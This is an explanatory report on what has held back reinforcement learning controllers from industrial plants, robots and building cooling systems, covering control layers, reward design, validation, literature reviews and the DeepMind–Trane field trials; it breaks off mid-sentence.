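# What blocked reinforcement learning from deployment in industrial control and robotics

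## How plants and robots are controlled, and what reinforcement learning would change

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. During the 2010s, programs trained this way beat the best human players at Go and learned dozens of video games from the screen alone. Engineers had reason to expect something similar in industry, because running a cooling plant or a chemical process also involves a long series of decisions with delayed effects. Results there have come more slowly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) report some real successes, especially in walking robots, but they find that the most notable milestones still came in simulations and games, where experience is easy to gather and mistakes break nothing.

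A working plant already has layers of controllers, which engineers have built up over a century. A learned controller has to replace one of these layers or fit between two of them, and much of what can go wrong depends on where it goes.

### The layers, on one distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. The feed enters partway up a tall vessel. A reboiler at the bottom boils the liquid, and the vapour rises through a stack of trays to a condenser, which turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the top product, the distillate, and the rest runs back down the column as reflux. The heavier product leaves at the bottom. More boiling and reflux make the products purer but use more energy. Distillation accounts for at least 40% of the energy used in refining and continuous chemical processing, according to *Distillation Improvement Opportunities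 Part 5*, a review by White, an industrial consultant. In his experience, many columns, if not most, use more energy than they need.

The bottom layer is the control loop. NIST, the US standards institute, describes its parts in a 2023 guide to securing industrial equipment: a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or motor acts on the process. On the column, a thermometer on one tray feeds a controller that opens or closes the reboiler's steam valve. The usual rule is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the valve signal *u* from the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

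$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds in proportion to the error. The second responds to the accumulated error, which removes the steady offset that the first leaves. The third responds to the error's rate of change. An engineer tunes three numbers and needs no model of the column. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) dates the first general-purpose three-term controller to 1939.

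According to White, the temperature loop has a cycle of one to five seconds. Temperature is a stand-in for product composition, which is what the operator cares about. An analyser can measure composition directly, but its results typically arrive about ten minutes late, and many analysers are available less than 90% of the time. Any controller that learns from product quality has the same delay in its feedback.

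These loops run on programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, or inside a distributed control system that links the controllers of a whole site. Their setpoints come from the supervisory layer above. In Skogestad's scheme the PID layer works in seconds, the supervisory layer in minutes and economic optimisation in hours. Supervision may consist of rules and linked PID controllers, for instance one that holds reflux in a fixed ratio to feed. Or it may use model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller holds a model of the column, predicts how the outputs *y* would respond to a planned sequence of moves, and picks the plan with the lowest cost:

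$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N} (y_k - y_{s,k})^{T} Q\,(y_k - y_{s,k}) + \Delta u_k^{T} R\,\Delta u_k$$

Here *y*ₛ is the setpoint, and the weights *Q* and *R* set the relative penalties on deviation from it and movement of the inputs. The controller considers only plans that stay within the limits, such as a maximum column pressure. It applies the first move of the chosen plan, takes new measurements and plans again.

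Economic objectives are handled at the top of the control hierarchy. Skogestad defines the economic cost of running a unit as the cost of its feed and energy minus the value of its products. Few plants have a separate layer to minimise that cost, so people do it by hand or engineers build it into the supervisory rules. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes the benefit of PID control as mainly technical, and says a significant economic gain usually requires a layer above it that optimises the setpoints. The supervisory layer is therefore the natural place for RL to produce an economic gain, but refineries and petrochemical plants have used MPC there since the late 1980s.

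Operators watch all this on screens. They change setpoints, answer alarms and can switch a loop to manual. Designers typically assume that an operator who must take the correct action on demand will fail one time in ten, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Even exceptional care can justify assuming no better than one failure in a hundred. For serious hazards, a plant therefore has a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and valves that bring the column to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers design and certify this system to a graded level of reliability, and usually keep it independent of the ordinary controls. Pressure relief valves provide a backup if it fails.

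A bad supervisory controller can therefore waste steam, spoil product and force a shutdown, but it should not be able to disable the shutdown itself. However, HSE points out that the more often a control system's failures require the protection to act, the greater the overall chance that the protection will fail when needed, and it expects designers to count those failures.

Cooling plants and many robots have the same structure. In a cooling plant, a typical setpoint is the chilled-water temperature. Tang and colleagues sort learned robot policies by the level of their commands: some send signals to joints and motors, some specify movements of the hand or body, and some call whole subroutines. Several walking robots combine a learned policy with a conventional low-level controller that absorbs disturbances.

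### The column as a reinforcement learning problem

RL describes a task in discrete steps. At step *t* the controller observes a state *s* and chooses an action *a*. The process moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the controller receives a reward *r*. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, nowadays often a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

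$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, only the immediate reward matters, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. Because the benefit of a good action may come late, many algorithms also learn an estimate *Q*(*s*,*a*) of the return that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Over many repetitions, a late success raises the estimates for the earlier actions that led to it.

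Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, put a two-product column into this form. The actions are the reflux rate and the boilup rate, which is how fast the reboiler makes vapour. The outputs are the compositions of the two products. In the general version of their scheme the state includes past outputs and past actions as well as the present distance from the setpoints, since one reading does not show which way a column is heading. The reward is the tracking error with a minus sign:

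$$r_t = -\left(|y_1 - y_{1,sp}| + |y_2 - y_{2,sp}|\right)$$

With γ at 0.95, an error 14 steps ahead weighs about half as much as the same error now. Training ran on a simplified linear model for 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, with random noise added to the actions to make the algorithm explore. The trained policy then brought the simulated products from various starting points to their setpoints within 75 minutes.

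The column is hard to control because its two inputs, boilup and reflux, have nearly equal and opposite effects on each output. In the model, one more unit of boilup eventually raises the first composition by 0.878 and the second by 1.082, while one more unit of reflux lowers them by 0.864 and 1.096. Raising both inputs by a unit therefore moves each composition by only about 0.014, whereas raising boilup and cutting reflux by a unit each moves them by about 1.7 and 2.2. A controller can easily shift the two compositions in the same direction but can hardly move them in opposite directions. Spielberg and colleagues therefore trained only on pairs of setpoints that lay close to each other, because an infeasible pair would drive the controller to its limits and accumulate negative reward. Choosing suitable pairs required someone who understood the column, even though the method was "model-free".

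That reward does not account for steam use. An engineer who wants savings could use Skogestad's economic cost with its sign reversed, but a learner would then sacrifice purity to save energy unless the purity specification was included as a penalty or a constraint. Nian, Liu and Huang (2020), in *A review On reinforcement learning*, warn that a reward with no penalty for moving the inputs can produce a controller that moves them constantly and wears out the equipment. When Spielberg and colleagues applied the tracking-error reward to a simulated air-conditioning system, the temperature settled away from its target, and longer episodes did not help. A different reward, which penalised any step on which the error failed to shrink, largely corrected the offset.

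RL can easily respect a limit on an action, because software can cut off any reflux rate outside the permitted range. A limit on an outcome, such as column pressure, is harder because it depends on how the process responds. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) express such limits as a requirement that the state stay within its permitted region at every step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The usual constrained forms of RL satisfy these limits only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. MPC includes the limits in the problem it solves at each step, and several versions have stability proofs. Those proofs depend on assumptions about the model, and real models are imperfect, but standard RL has no equivalent proofs.

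### Where the learning happens

A policy can learn on the plant itself, which avoids errors from an inaccurate model, but every experiment uses real product and real time. Nian and colleagues worked out how long training would take in a very simple case, a pilot-scale pump with one pressure to control and one speed to adjust. Their algorithm needed two million seconds of operation, or 23 days. They called that unreasonable for a live process, so they fitted a crude model of the pump and finished the training in a few minutes of computing.

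The algorithm can also learn offline, from records of how the plant ran under its previous controller. This requires no experiments. But a well-run column stays close to its setpoints for years, so its records contain few examples of the unfamiliar actions a better policy might take, and hardly any of what follows a serious mistake.

Most work therefore trains the policy in a simulator. The policy then loses performance when it runs on real equipment, a loss called the simulation-to-reality gap. Nian and colleagues show how large the loss can be with an artificial example. They took a process that obeys *y* = *u*₁² + *u*₂ + 6, collected three data points, and fitted the model *y* = 4*u*₁ + 2*u*₂. The model matches all three points exactly, but a policy trained on it earned a total reward of −150 on the model and −6,255 on the true process. Years of plant records can mislead in the same way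 if they cover only a narrow operating range, even though they contain far more than three points.

Robot builders have considerably narrowed the gap between simulators and real robots. According to Tang and colleagues, builders measure how real motors respond and add that to the simulator, and they randomly vary friction, mass and other properties during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one set of values. Policies for four-legged robots now often go straight from simulator to hardware. In process control, some researchers train the policy on an approximate model first and then let it adjust on the plant, which still requires some live experimentation, but less than training entirely on the plant.

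### How far a deployment goes

"Deployed" can mean many different things. Tang and colleagues grade robot studies on six levels: simulation only, limited laboratory tests, varied laboratory tests, confined real-world conditions, varied real-world conditions, and commercial products. They concede that the grading is partly subjective because many papers describe a single real-world trial. The levels are based on where a policy has worked, but for a plant, how much authority the policy had is just as important.

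| Stage of deployment | What the policy does on the column | What stands between a bad decision and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | Runs a model of the column | No equipment is involved |
| Advice to an operator | Proposes a setpoint, which a person may enter or ignore | The operator, and every layer below |
| Closed-loop setpoints with a fallback | Sends setpoints to the PID loops with no person in between | Setpoint limits, the PID loops, the fallback controller, the safety system |
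| Direct actuation | Moves the reflux and steam valves itself | Valve limits, any fallback, the safety system |
| Continued learning in service | Keeps changing as new data arrive, whether it sends setpoints or valve signals | The same protections, but earlier tests describe an earlier policy |

A fallback controller is a conventional controller that takes over when someone stops the learned one or when a measurement crosses a limit. It keeps the column running, whereas the safety instrumented system may shut it down.

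Plant operators have most reason to resist continued learning, the stage that researchers promised in early papers. Spielberg and colleagues tested it on a simulated paper-drying process by suddenly doubling the process's response to steam. The policy stopped working, the moisture drifted off target, and the algorithm needed about 400 seconds to learn a new policy. That is impressive in simulation, but on a real paper machine the algorithm would be experimenting for those 400 seconds while the process was already upset.

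### Five candidate barriers, and what would count as evidence

Safety is the first possible barrier, because a policy might drive equipment into a state that injures people or damages the plant, either while it learns or afterwards. Validation is a separate problem and requires gathering enough evidence, before and during use, that the policy will behave acceptably in new conditions. Reward and constraint specification fails when nobody can turn what the operator wants into a number to maximise and limits to respect. Liability becomes a barrier when the parties cannot agree on who is responsible for damage. Cost becomes a barrier when building and maintaining the policy costs more than its improvement over existing PID or MPC controllers is worth.

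The five overlap. NIST calls for exhaustive testing before industrial systems go live and notes that software updates may require fresh validation, so a policy that keeps updating itself creates a validation problem even if it never does anything dangerous. Nian and colleagues observe that after an incident the root cause inside a neural network is nearly impossible to identify, which complicates validation and, even more, liability. They also strengthen the cost argument. If an MPC controller finds the true optimum on a given model, they do not expect a policy trained on that model to beat it, so the case for the learned controller must rest on faster computation or on adapting to the real plant.

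Researchers readily mention these barriers, but a mention is weak evidence that a barrier blocked deployment. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge in process control. That remark describes an unsolved research problem without identifying a plant where it stopped an installation. Authors who are about to offer a solution also have good reason to stress the difficulty.

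Better evidence that an obstacle blocked deployment comes from a specific project in which a policy was ready for a given stage, the owner refused, withdrew or restricted it, and someone with the power to decide recorded the reason at the time. The evidence is stronger if the owner went ahead once the obstacle was gone, for example by letting the policy choose setpoints after engineers had added a fallback. It is weaker if operators of similar plants faced the same obstacle and proceeded, as ENEOS Materials in Japan did when it kept a learned controller in service on a distillation column. In that case, the obstacle made deployment harder but did not prevent it. The stage also matters, because an objection that rules out direct actuation may not apply to a policy that only gives advice or chooses setpoints.

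MPC handles limits explicitly and has decades of theory behind it, yet Skogestad reports that outside refining and petrochemicals it spread much more slowly than people expected in the 1990s. He attributes this partly to the cost of obtaining and maintaining the model. When a plant has turned down both MPC and RL, explanations that apply only to RL are somewhat suspect.

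## What literature reviews and process engineers say stands in the way

People usually turn to literature reviews to explain why so few plants run learned controllers. These reviews sort published studies by industry and algorithm and end with a list of obstacles. The lists explain well what makes RL technically difficult, but they are a poor guide to which difficulty stopped a particular project.

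### How many studies left the simulator

For *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025) searched the databases ScienceDirect and IEEE Xplore for papers that mention RL together with "process industries" or "process manufacturing", and added title searches for sectors such as steel and mining. They followed PRISMA, a standard for reporting how reviewers found papers and why they discarded them. The searches returned 192 records, of which 62 studies remained after they removed duplicates, material without peer review and papers on other subjects. Chemical plants account for 19 of these, and steel, oil and gas, food and mining are the next largest groups. About half of the 62 concern process control and a fifth concern scheduling.

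Paz Ramos and Busboom report that most of the applications stayed in simulation, but they give no figure. They noted the technological setting of each study, such as a simulator, a digital twin (a detailed model of a particular plant) or a live system, but their tables, which cover 52 of the 62 studies, leave it out. The accompanying descriptions mention physical tests in only a few cases. In one, a policy trained first in simulation later controlled a real three-tank rig. In another, researchers used RL to choose the settings for hot-forging steel and checked the result by experiment.

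*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Process Control in Industry 4.0*, a 2024 review of work on robot arms, welding, injection moulding and similar manufacturing processes, also reports that only a minority of studies validated their methods on physical equipment. In one that did, researchers tested a laser-welding controller in a laboratory and then in a less predictable industrial setting.

Even an exact count of simulation-only studies would be weak evidence of what blocked deployment. Many of these researchers were testing an algorithm and never asked a plant for access. Judging whether RL is unusual would also require the share of MPC papers that stop at simulation, which Paz Ramos and Busboom do not give. MPC has run refineries for decades, so a high share of simulation-only papers would not mean that industry had rejected it.

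The search also missed relevant work. Paz Ramos and Busboom mention one example their search terms did not find, a learned controller for a thickener, which is a tank that settles solids out of mining slurry. Bloor and colleagues describe a learned controller that regulated acidity in real open-air photobioreactors. It began by imitating a PID controller and then adjusted itself daily on the live system. Neither that project nor the ENEOS Materials column appears in Paz Ramos and Busboom's tables.

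Paz Ramos and Busboom end with five priorities: pilot trials on physical systems, algorithms with verifiable safety and stability, less dependence on plant data, policies that operators can interpret, and shared benchmarks. They give two reasons for the lack of deployment in the chemical industry: engineers have no standard procedure for moving a policy from simulator to plant, and designs that combine RL with MPC need accurate models. For pharmaceutical production, they cite safety and cost. But they name no project that an owner turned down for any of these reasons.

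### The nine challenges

Many of these obstacles are among the nine difficulties that Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind, listed in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They argued that practical use had lagged because RL research relies on assumptions that real systems rarely satisfy.

| Challenge | Why it matters on a real system |
|---|---|
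| Learning from fixed logs | The first policy often has to come from the old controller's records, and owners usually require a minimum performance before they grant access |
| Few live samples | Exploration costs money, and often only one copy of the system exists |
| Many continuous measurements and actions | A data-centre cooling plant has a large number of sensors and actuators |
| Safety constraints | Violations are rare in the logs, and owners often assume limits without writing them down |
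| Hidden or changing conditions | Nobody measures the wear in a motor or the build-up in a pipe |
| Unclear or competing objectives | Once a policy improves one quantity, owners discover others that they also care about |
| Explanations | Operators want to know what the controller intends and why it failed |
| Real-time decisions | The policy must keep up with the system, within milliseconds on a robot or minutes in a building |
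| Delays | Sensors, actuators and rewards may all respond late |

Four of the nine (few samples, many variables, delays and real-time decisions) had appeared in an earlier list for robots by Hester and Stone. The nine cover safety, validation and specification well, but this influential list omits two of the five candidate barriers, liability and whether a learned controller improves on the existing one by enough to pay for itself. Cost comes up mainly as the expense of running the system and collecting data. These gaps are understandable in a paper addressed to algorithm researchers.

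Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that the first policy's performance often determines whether the owner allows access at all, and that much of the work of deployment goes into formulating the reward. These remarks are more useful here than the list itself because they concern decisions in real projects. But they come without cases, so a reader cannot tell how often an owner refused or what happened next.

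The 2024 manufacturing review cites the extended version of this work when discussing safety limits. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a study of a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, cites it when discussing learning during operation. When several reviews name the same obstacle, they may therefore be repeating one early opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

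In the extended version, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues tested every challenge except explanation. They trained two of the strongest algorithms of the time for 30,000 episodes on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a simple walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Then they made the tasks more realistic. Sensors that froze or dropped out reduced performance significantly. Changing a physical property after training, such as the length of the pole, often made the policy fail completely. When they combined mild versions of several challenges, both algorithms failed quickly.

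Their test of competing objectives used a simple mixture:

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{constraints}}$$

Here *r*<sub>task</sub> is the original reward, *r*<sub>constraints</sub> counts the safety limits satisfied at that step, and α sets the balance between them. As α rose, the policies soon began to take the limits into account, but too high a value ruined their performance on the task. The algorithm cannot determine the right α, because it depends on how much performance the owner will give up for fewer violations.

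These experiments show that the difficulties hindered the algorithms of 2020, but they cannot establish which difficulties matter to a plant, because no one loses production when a simulated humanoid fails.

### Guarantees, and what old records can prove

Bloor and colleagues suggest that the gap between simulation and industry is "perhaps" due to the number of samples that RL algorithms need. They are more definite that constrained RL usually enforces limits only on average, so a policy that badly exceeds a pressure limit in one run out of a hundred can still satisfy the constraint. This average also applies only to the finished policy, while process plants typically need their limits to hold during training too.

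Researchers have partial remedies for constraint violations. Some train the policy against a tighter limit than the real one, so that moderate errors don't exceed the real limit. Others let the policy choose only among actions that satisfy known constraints.

Conventional controllers also lack some of the hard guarantees demanded of reinforcement learning. A PID loop has no built-in way to keep every other variable in the plant within its limits, and plants have separate safety systems because ordinary control sometimes fails. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues hold learned controllers to a stricter standard, under which a fallback may exist but designers should not explicitly rely on it. Much existing equipment would fail that standard if owners applied it to every controller. The lack of a guarantee is a stronger objection to a policy that explores on a live plant than to a fixed policy that chooses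 setpoints within a narrow range.

Validation is harder to dismiss. An owner might reasonably ask for proof, from the plant's own records, that the new policy would have done better than the old controller. The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(u_t^m \mid x_t^m)}{\pi_\beta(u_t^m \mid x_t^m)}$$

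*M* is the number of recorded runs and *G*<sub>m</sub> is the return of run *m*. Each fraction compares how likely the new policy π and the old controller π<sub>β</sub> are to take the recorded action *u* in state *x*.

Suppose that, in a certain state, the old controller always set the reflux on a distillation column to 50 units, and the new policy would always choose 52. The new policy has zero probability of choosing 50, so one of the fractions is zero, which makes the whole product zero, and the run contributes nothing. If the two controllers agree at every step, each fraction equals one and the formula returns the old controller's score. Engineers can therefore use the records to evaluate only a policy that makes the same choices as the old controller.

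Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers are deterministic in this way. Equipment wear adds another problem because old records no longer match the plant's current behavior. More elaborate estimators reduce the random error but do not solve either problem. An owner who wants evidence before deciding whether to permit a live trial has to either trust a simulator or permit the trial to get that evidence.

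### Badgwell's test and the error that remains

Control engineers start by asking what any industrial controller must do. In a talk from around 2022, *A Practitioner’s Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications*, Badgwell proposed that a control technology must be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. An offset-free controller returns the measurement fully to its setpoint after a lasting disturbance, and a nominally stable one settles down when the plant behaves as its model predicts. He concluded that deep RL was unlikely to replace PID or MPC.

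A small example shows why an offset is a serious objection. Let *x* be the deviation from the setpoint, *u* the control action and *d* a constant disturbance, such as feed that arrives colder than usual:

$$\dot{x} = -x + u + d$$

A proportional controller sets *u* = −*kx*, which gives

$$\dot{x} = -(1+k)x + d, \qquad x_{\text{steady}} = \frac{d}{1+k}$$

With *k* = 9 and *d* = 1, the deviation settles at 0.1. Raising *k* to 99 reduces it to 0.01, but the controller then reacts violently to measurement noise, and the deviation still never reaches zero.

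Integral action removes the steady-state error. The controller also accumulates the error *x* in a variable *z*, which changes at rate *x*, and sets *u* = −*kx* − *k*ᵢ*z*. The system can rest only when *z* stops changing, which requires *x* to be zero. With *k* and *k*ᵢ both equal to 9, the error peaks at about 0.08 and falls below 0.001 within five time units.

A neural network that receives only the current error has the same weakness as the proportional controller. To hold *x* at zero against a disturbance *d*, it must output exactly −*d* when *x* = 0. But it has only one output for that input, so it can cancel only one size of disturbance. More training cannot change this. A network that also receives past measurements could infer the disturbance, but its estimate is not guaranteed to be exact.

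The designer can instead give the network *z* as an input. Any steady state then has zero error, just as with integral control. The designer must still show that the system reaches a steady state, because the network might ignore *z* or drive a valve to its limit. This replaces the offset problem with a stability problem, which is also on Badgwell's list.

Hybrid designs avoid most of this by keeping the integral term in a conventional controller and using RL to tune the controller's gains. In the example, any fixed *k* above −1 and any fixed *k*ᵢ above zero give a stable loop with no offset. An engineer can easily restrict the network to such values because the gains are its output. Delays in real processes narrow the safe range, and gains that keep changing can invalidate the stability proof, but proving stability is still much easier than it is for an unrestricted network.

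Bloor and colleagues describe several designs of this type. In one, the policy network contains a PID controller. In another, a policy trained on many simulated processes tunes the controllers of new ones. In a third, RL sets an economic schedule and an MPC layer below it enforces the limits. If the policy only chooses setpoints, the PID loops remove the offset from them, and the main risk is that the policy picks a poor one.

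Offset is therefore a strong argument against letting a policy move the valves directly, but it does little to rule out using one for supervision or advice. Badgwell similarly saw possible uses for deep RL in tuning controllers, advising operators during upsets, and managing plant-wide disturbances such as changes in the weather.

### How much weight the lists can bear

These lists differ on which obstacle matters most. Bloor and colleagues tentatively point to sample requirements. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025), a benchmark paper for industrial control, calls reward design "a primary obstacle", partly because it can take a long time to tell whether a policy is learning anything meaningful. Paz Ramos and Busboom make the simulation-to-reality gap their top priority. The 2024 manufacturing review sorts obstacles by the project stage at which they arise, which is useful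 for planning but does not rank them. None of these sources compares how many projects each obstacle stopped.

Several of these authors have worked on the remedies they favour. Bloor and several of his co-authors have developed an RL algorithm for cases where data are expensive. Paz Ramos and Busboom, who recommend digital twins, had already written a review of digital twins combined with RL. Badgwell, who thinks RL may help to tune controllers, is named on a patent for using RL to tune PID controllers. This doesn't make them wrong, since people often choose a problem because they think it is important.

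Selective publication further distorts the record, because both failed and successful industrial projects can go unreported. A company that abandons a trial has little reason to write a paper about it, and its supplier has even less, so the failed projects that could best identify a barrier are the most likely to be missing. A company whose learned controller works well may also keep quiet, to protect an advantage or because nobody there needs publications. Academics can publish simulated results without anyone's permission, so the literature would be full of simulations even if industry were fairly willing to try RL.

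Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, judge from their analysis and experience that soft sensors have spread furthest in the process industries, while RL has found only niche applications. A soft sensor is a model that estimates something hard to measure, such as product quality, from easier measurements such as temperature and pressure. Plants have thus been willing to use models learned from data, at least when the model estimates a quantity and something else decides how to act on it. This suggests that part of the problem with RL is that it lets the model control the process. However, soft sensors are also easier to build and to check against laboratory samples, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to control.

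The managers and operators who have approved, restricted or stopped a learned controller are best placed to rank the barriers, but reviews of published papers seldom capture their reasons, and test facilities cannot fully substitute for their experience. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* acknowledges that its research factory is a single case and says that additional technical, organisational and economic challenges are to be expected in production plants. General survey questions about the risks of AI would probably produce another list with safety at the top, so it would be more useful to ask each manager about one actual decision: what the policy was allowed to control, what the alternative was, and what would have changed the decision.

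## Experiments that learned on working cooling plants

Cooling plants are well suited to trials in which a policy learns on real equipment, because energy use is easy to meter and a conventional controller can usually take over. Even so, few researchers have run such trials. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) in buildings. It found field tests in 16 of 654 RL papers (about 2.4%) and 90 of 2,238 papers on model predictive control (MPC) (about 4%). MPC research on buildings took off about a decade earlier and has also stayed mostly in simulation, so the small number of RL field tests is weak evidence of a barrier specific to RL.

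*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two of the most informative trials. DeepMind and Google ran them with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, the software that controls a building's equipment. One trial was at a university, where a single plant cooled several buildings, and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The algorithm extended one that Google had used in its own data centres.

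In plants like these, chillers cool the water that circulates through the building. A second loop of water, the condenser loop, carries heat from the chillers to cooling towers, where evaporation releases it outdoors. If the tower fans work harder, the condenser water gets colder and the chillers need less power. The best balance between fan power and chiller power depends on the weather, the cooling load and the number of machines running. Trane's existing controller set this balance with fixed rules. During the trials, a learned policy replaced those rules and chose up to 12 settings every five minutes, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. Lower-level control loops carried them out.

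### Alternating days at two sites

Each site had only one plant, so Luo and colleagues could not run both controllers in the same weather. They alternated the controllers daily for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once every two weeks. They discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller might still be affecting the plant. They sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers only within a band, and weighted each band by the time spent in it.

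An invented example shows why the bands matter. Suppose a plant draws 200 kW in mild hours and 500 kW in hot ones under the rules, and 170 kW and 490 kW under the policy. If half of the rules' hours were hot but only 40% of the policy's were, the raw averages would be 350 and 298 kW, an apparent saving of 15%. Comparing within bands and weighting them equally gives a saving of 20 kW in 350, or about 6%.

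The policy used about 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. This is better evidence than most field trials provide, because Luo and colleagues measured their baseline in the same plant over the same months. Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71% of the trials they reviewed used methods that may give unreliable estimates, such as running for only a few days or comparing a real building with a simulated baseline. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 23% against simulated baselines and 17% against measured ones.

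Luo and colleagues give no margin of error for their savings figures, and the savings grew as the trial went on. They suggest three possible reasons for the growth: more data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The policy did best in cool weather and at low load, since equipment running near full capacity leaves it few choices. Both trials took place between seasons, so savings would probably be smaller at a plant that runs at high load all summer.

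The measured savings also depend on the baseline. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules while preparing the sites, which made them a stronger baseline than an average plant would have. But in the data Luo and colleagues show, the rules held the condenser-water setpoint constant, and much of the policy's advantage came from lowering it. Many engineers would instead let that setpoint follow the wet-bulb temperature, which measures how far evaporation can cool water. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) simulated a chiller plant in Brisbane and found that such a rule came within 1.3% of a near-optimal controller. Their model is small and idealised, so we can't use it to estimate how much a better rule would have saved at Trane's sites. But the result suggests that better rules alone could have achieved some of the 9%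 and 13% savings.

### From 100,000 candidates to one action

Luo and colleagues used a policy that predicts the results of many possible actions and picks one, whereas most deep RL systems use a neural network that outputs an action directly.

The predictions came from an ensemble of ten neural networks, which the software retrained every day. Each network took 50 sensor readings and 12 proposed settings as input. It predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach in that time. The networks had the same structure but started from different random weights and received the data in a different order. They tended to agree about situations common in the data and disagree about rare ones. The standard deviation of their predictions, here called the spread, therefore served as a rough measure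 of uncertainty.

Every five minutes the software generates candidate actions. Even a coarse grid, with four values for each continuous setting, would give about 10 million combinations. The software discards those that break a limit on the settings themselves, which leaves about 100,000. Most of these lie close to the current settings, with a few further away. The networks then predict the outcome of every candidate, and the software keeps only those that satisfy

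$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u$$

for each upper limit *u*. Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the ensemble's mean prediction for the constrained measurement and σ<sub>c</sub> is the spread. The constant α sets the safety margin, and Luo and colleagues used 1. From the survivors, the software normally sends the action with the lowest value of

$$\mu_E(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_E(s,a)$$

where μ<sub>E</sub> and σ<sub>E</sub> are the mean and spread of the predicted power.

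The table shows three candidates that differ only in the chilled-water setpoint. All the numbers are invented. The supply water must stay at or below 9.0 °C.

| Setpoint (invented) | Predicted peak temperature, mean and spread | Sum to compare with 9.0 °C | Predicted power, mean and spread | Power score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 6.4 and 0.2 °C | 6.6 °C | 410 and 5 kW | 415 kW | Allowed, but costs more |
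| 7 °C | 7.5 and 0.3 °C | 7.8 °C | 390 and 8 kW | 398 kW | Sent to the plant |
| 8 °C | 8.6 and 0.6 °C | 9.2 °C | 370 and 15 kW | 385 kW | Removed by the filter |

The 8 °C setpoint would save the most energy, and the networks' mean predicted peak temperature is within the limit. The software removes this setpoint because the networks' predictions of the peak vary too much.

The software explores in 5% of decisions. It reverses the sign of the spread in the power score, so that uncertainty counts in an action's favour, and picks at random with a preference for promising candidates. It still chooses only among actions that passed the filter, so in the example it would not try 8 °C until the networks agreed more closely about it.

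A margin of one standard deviation is thin. If prediction errors were normally distributed with that spread, an action that only just passed would break its limit about one time in six. But the building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it on. The rules also took over again if the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action, and an operator had to flip a switch before the policy could resume. At the site for which Luo and colleagues show results, the policy stayed within the limits about as often as the rules did.

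These owners accepted exploration and daily retraining in occupied buildings without proof that every temperature limit would hold. The lack of a hard guarantee, which reviewers often list as an obstacle, did not prevent closed-loop control here because the consequences of a small violation were mild and the fallback was familiar.

### Why the old records taught the networks so little

A reading every five minutes gives only about 300 samples a day, and the managers expected the policy to perform as well as the existing rules within a few weeks. Operation under those rules had produced less than a year of records, but even that looked like a good head start for training the policy.

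The networks trained on these records predicted energy use accurately, but their predictions hardly changed with the proposed settings, which made them useless for control. The rules were deterministic and had held many settings constant, so a network could predict well from the weather and the load alone. Average prediction error, the usual check, did not reveal the fault because the test data came from the same rules.

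Luo and colleagues found the problem by borrowing an idea from software engineering, the unit test, which checks one small behaviour at a time. HVAC engineers told them, for example, that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. The records confirmed it: at a load of about 200 tons of cooling (roughly 700 kW), two chillers used more power than one, while at 800 tons they used less. A test took a real moment with two chillers running, changed the number to one, left everything else alone and compared the change in predicted power with the change the engineers expected. Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen such relationships and combined them into one score:

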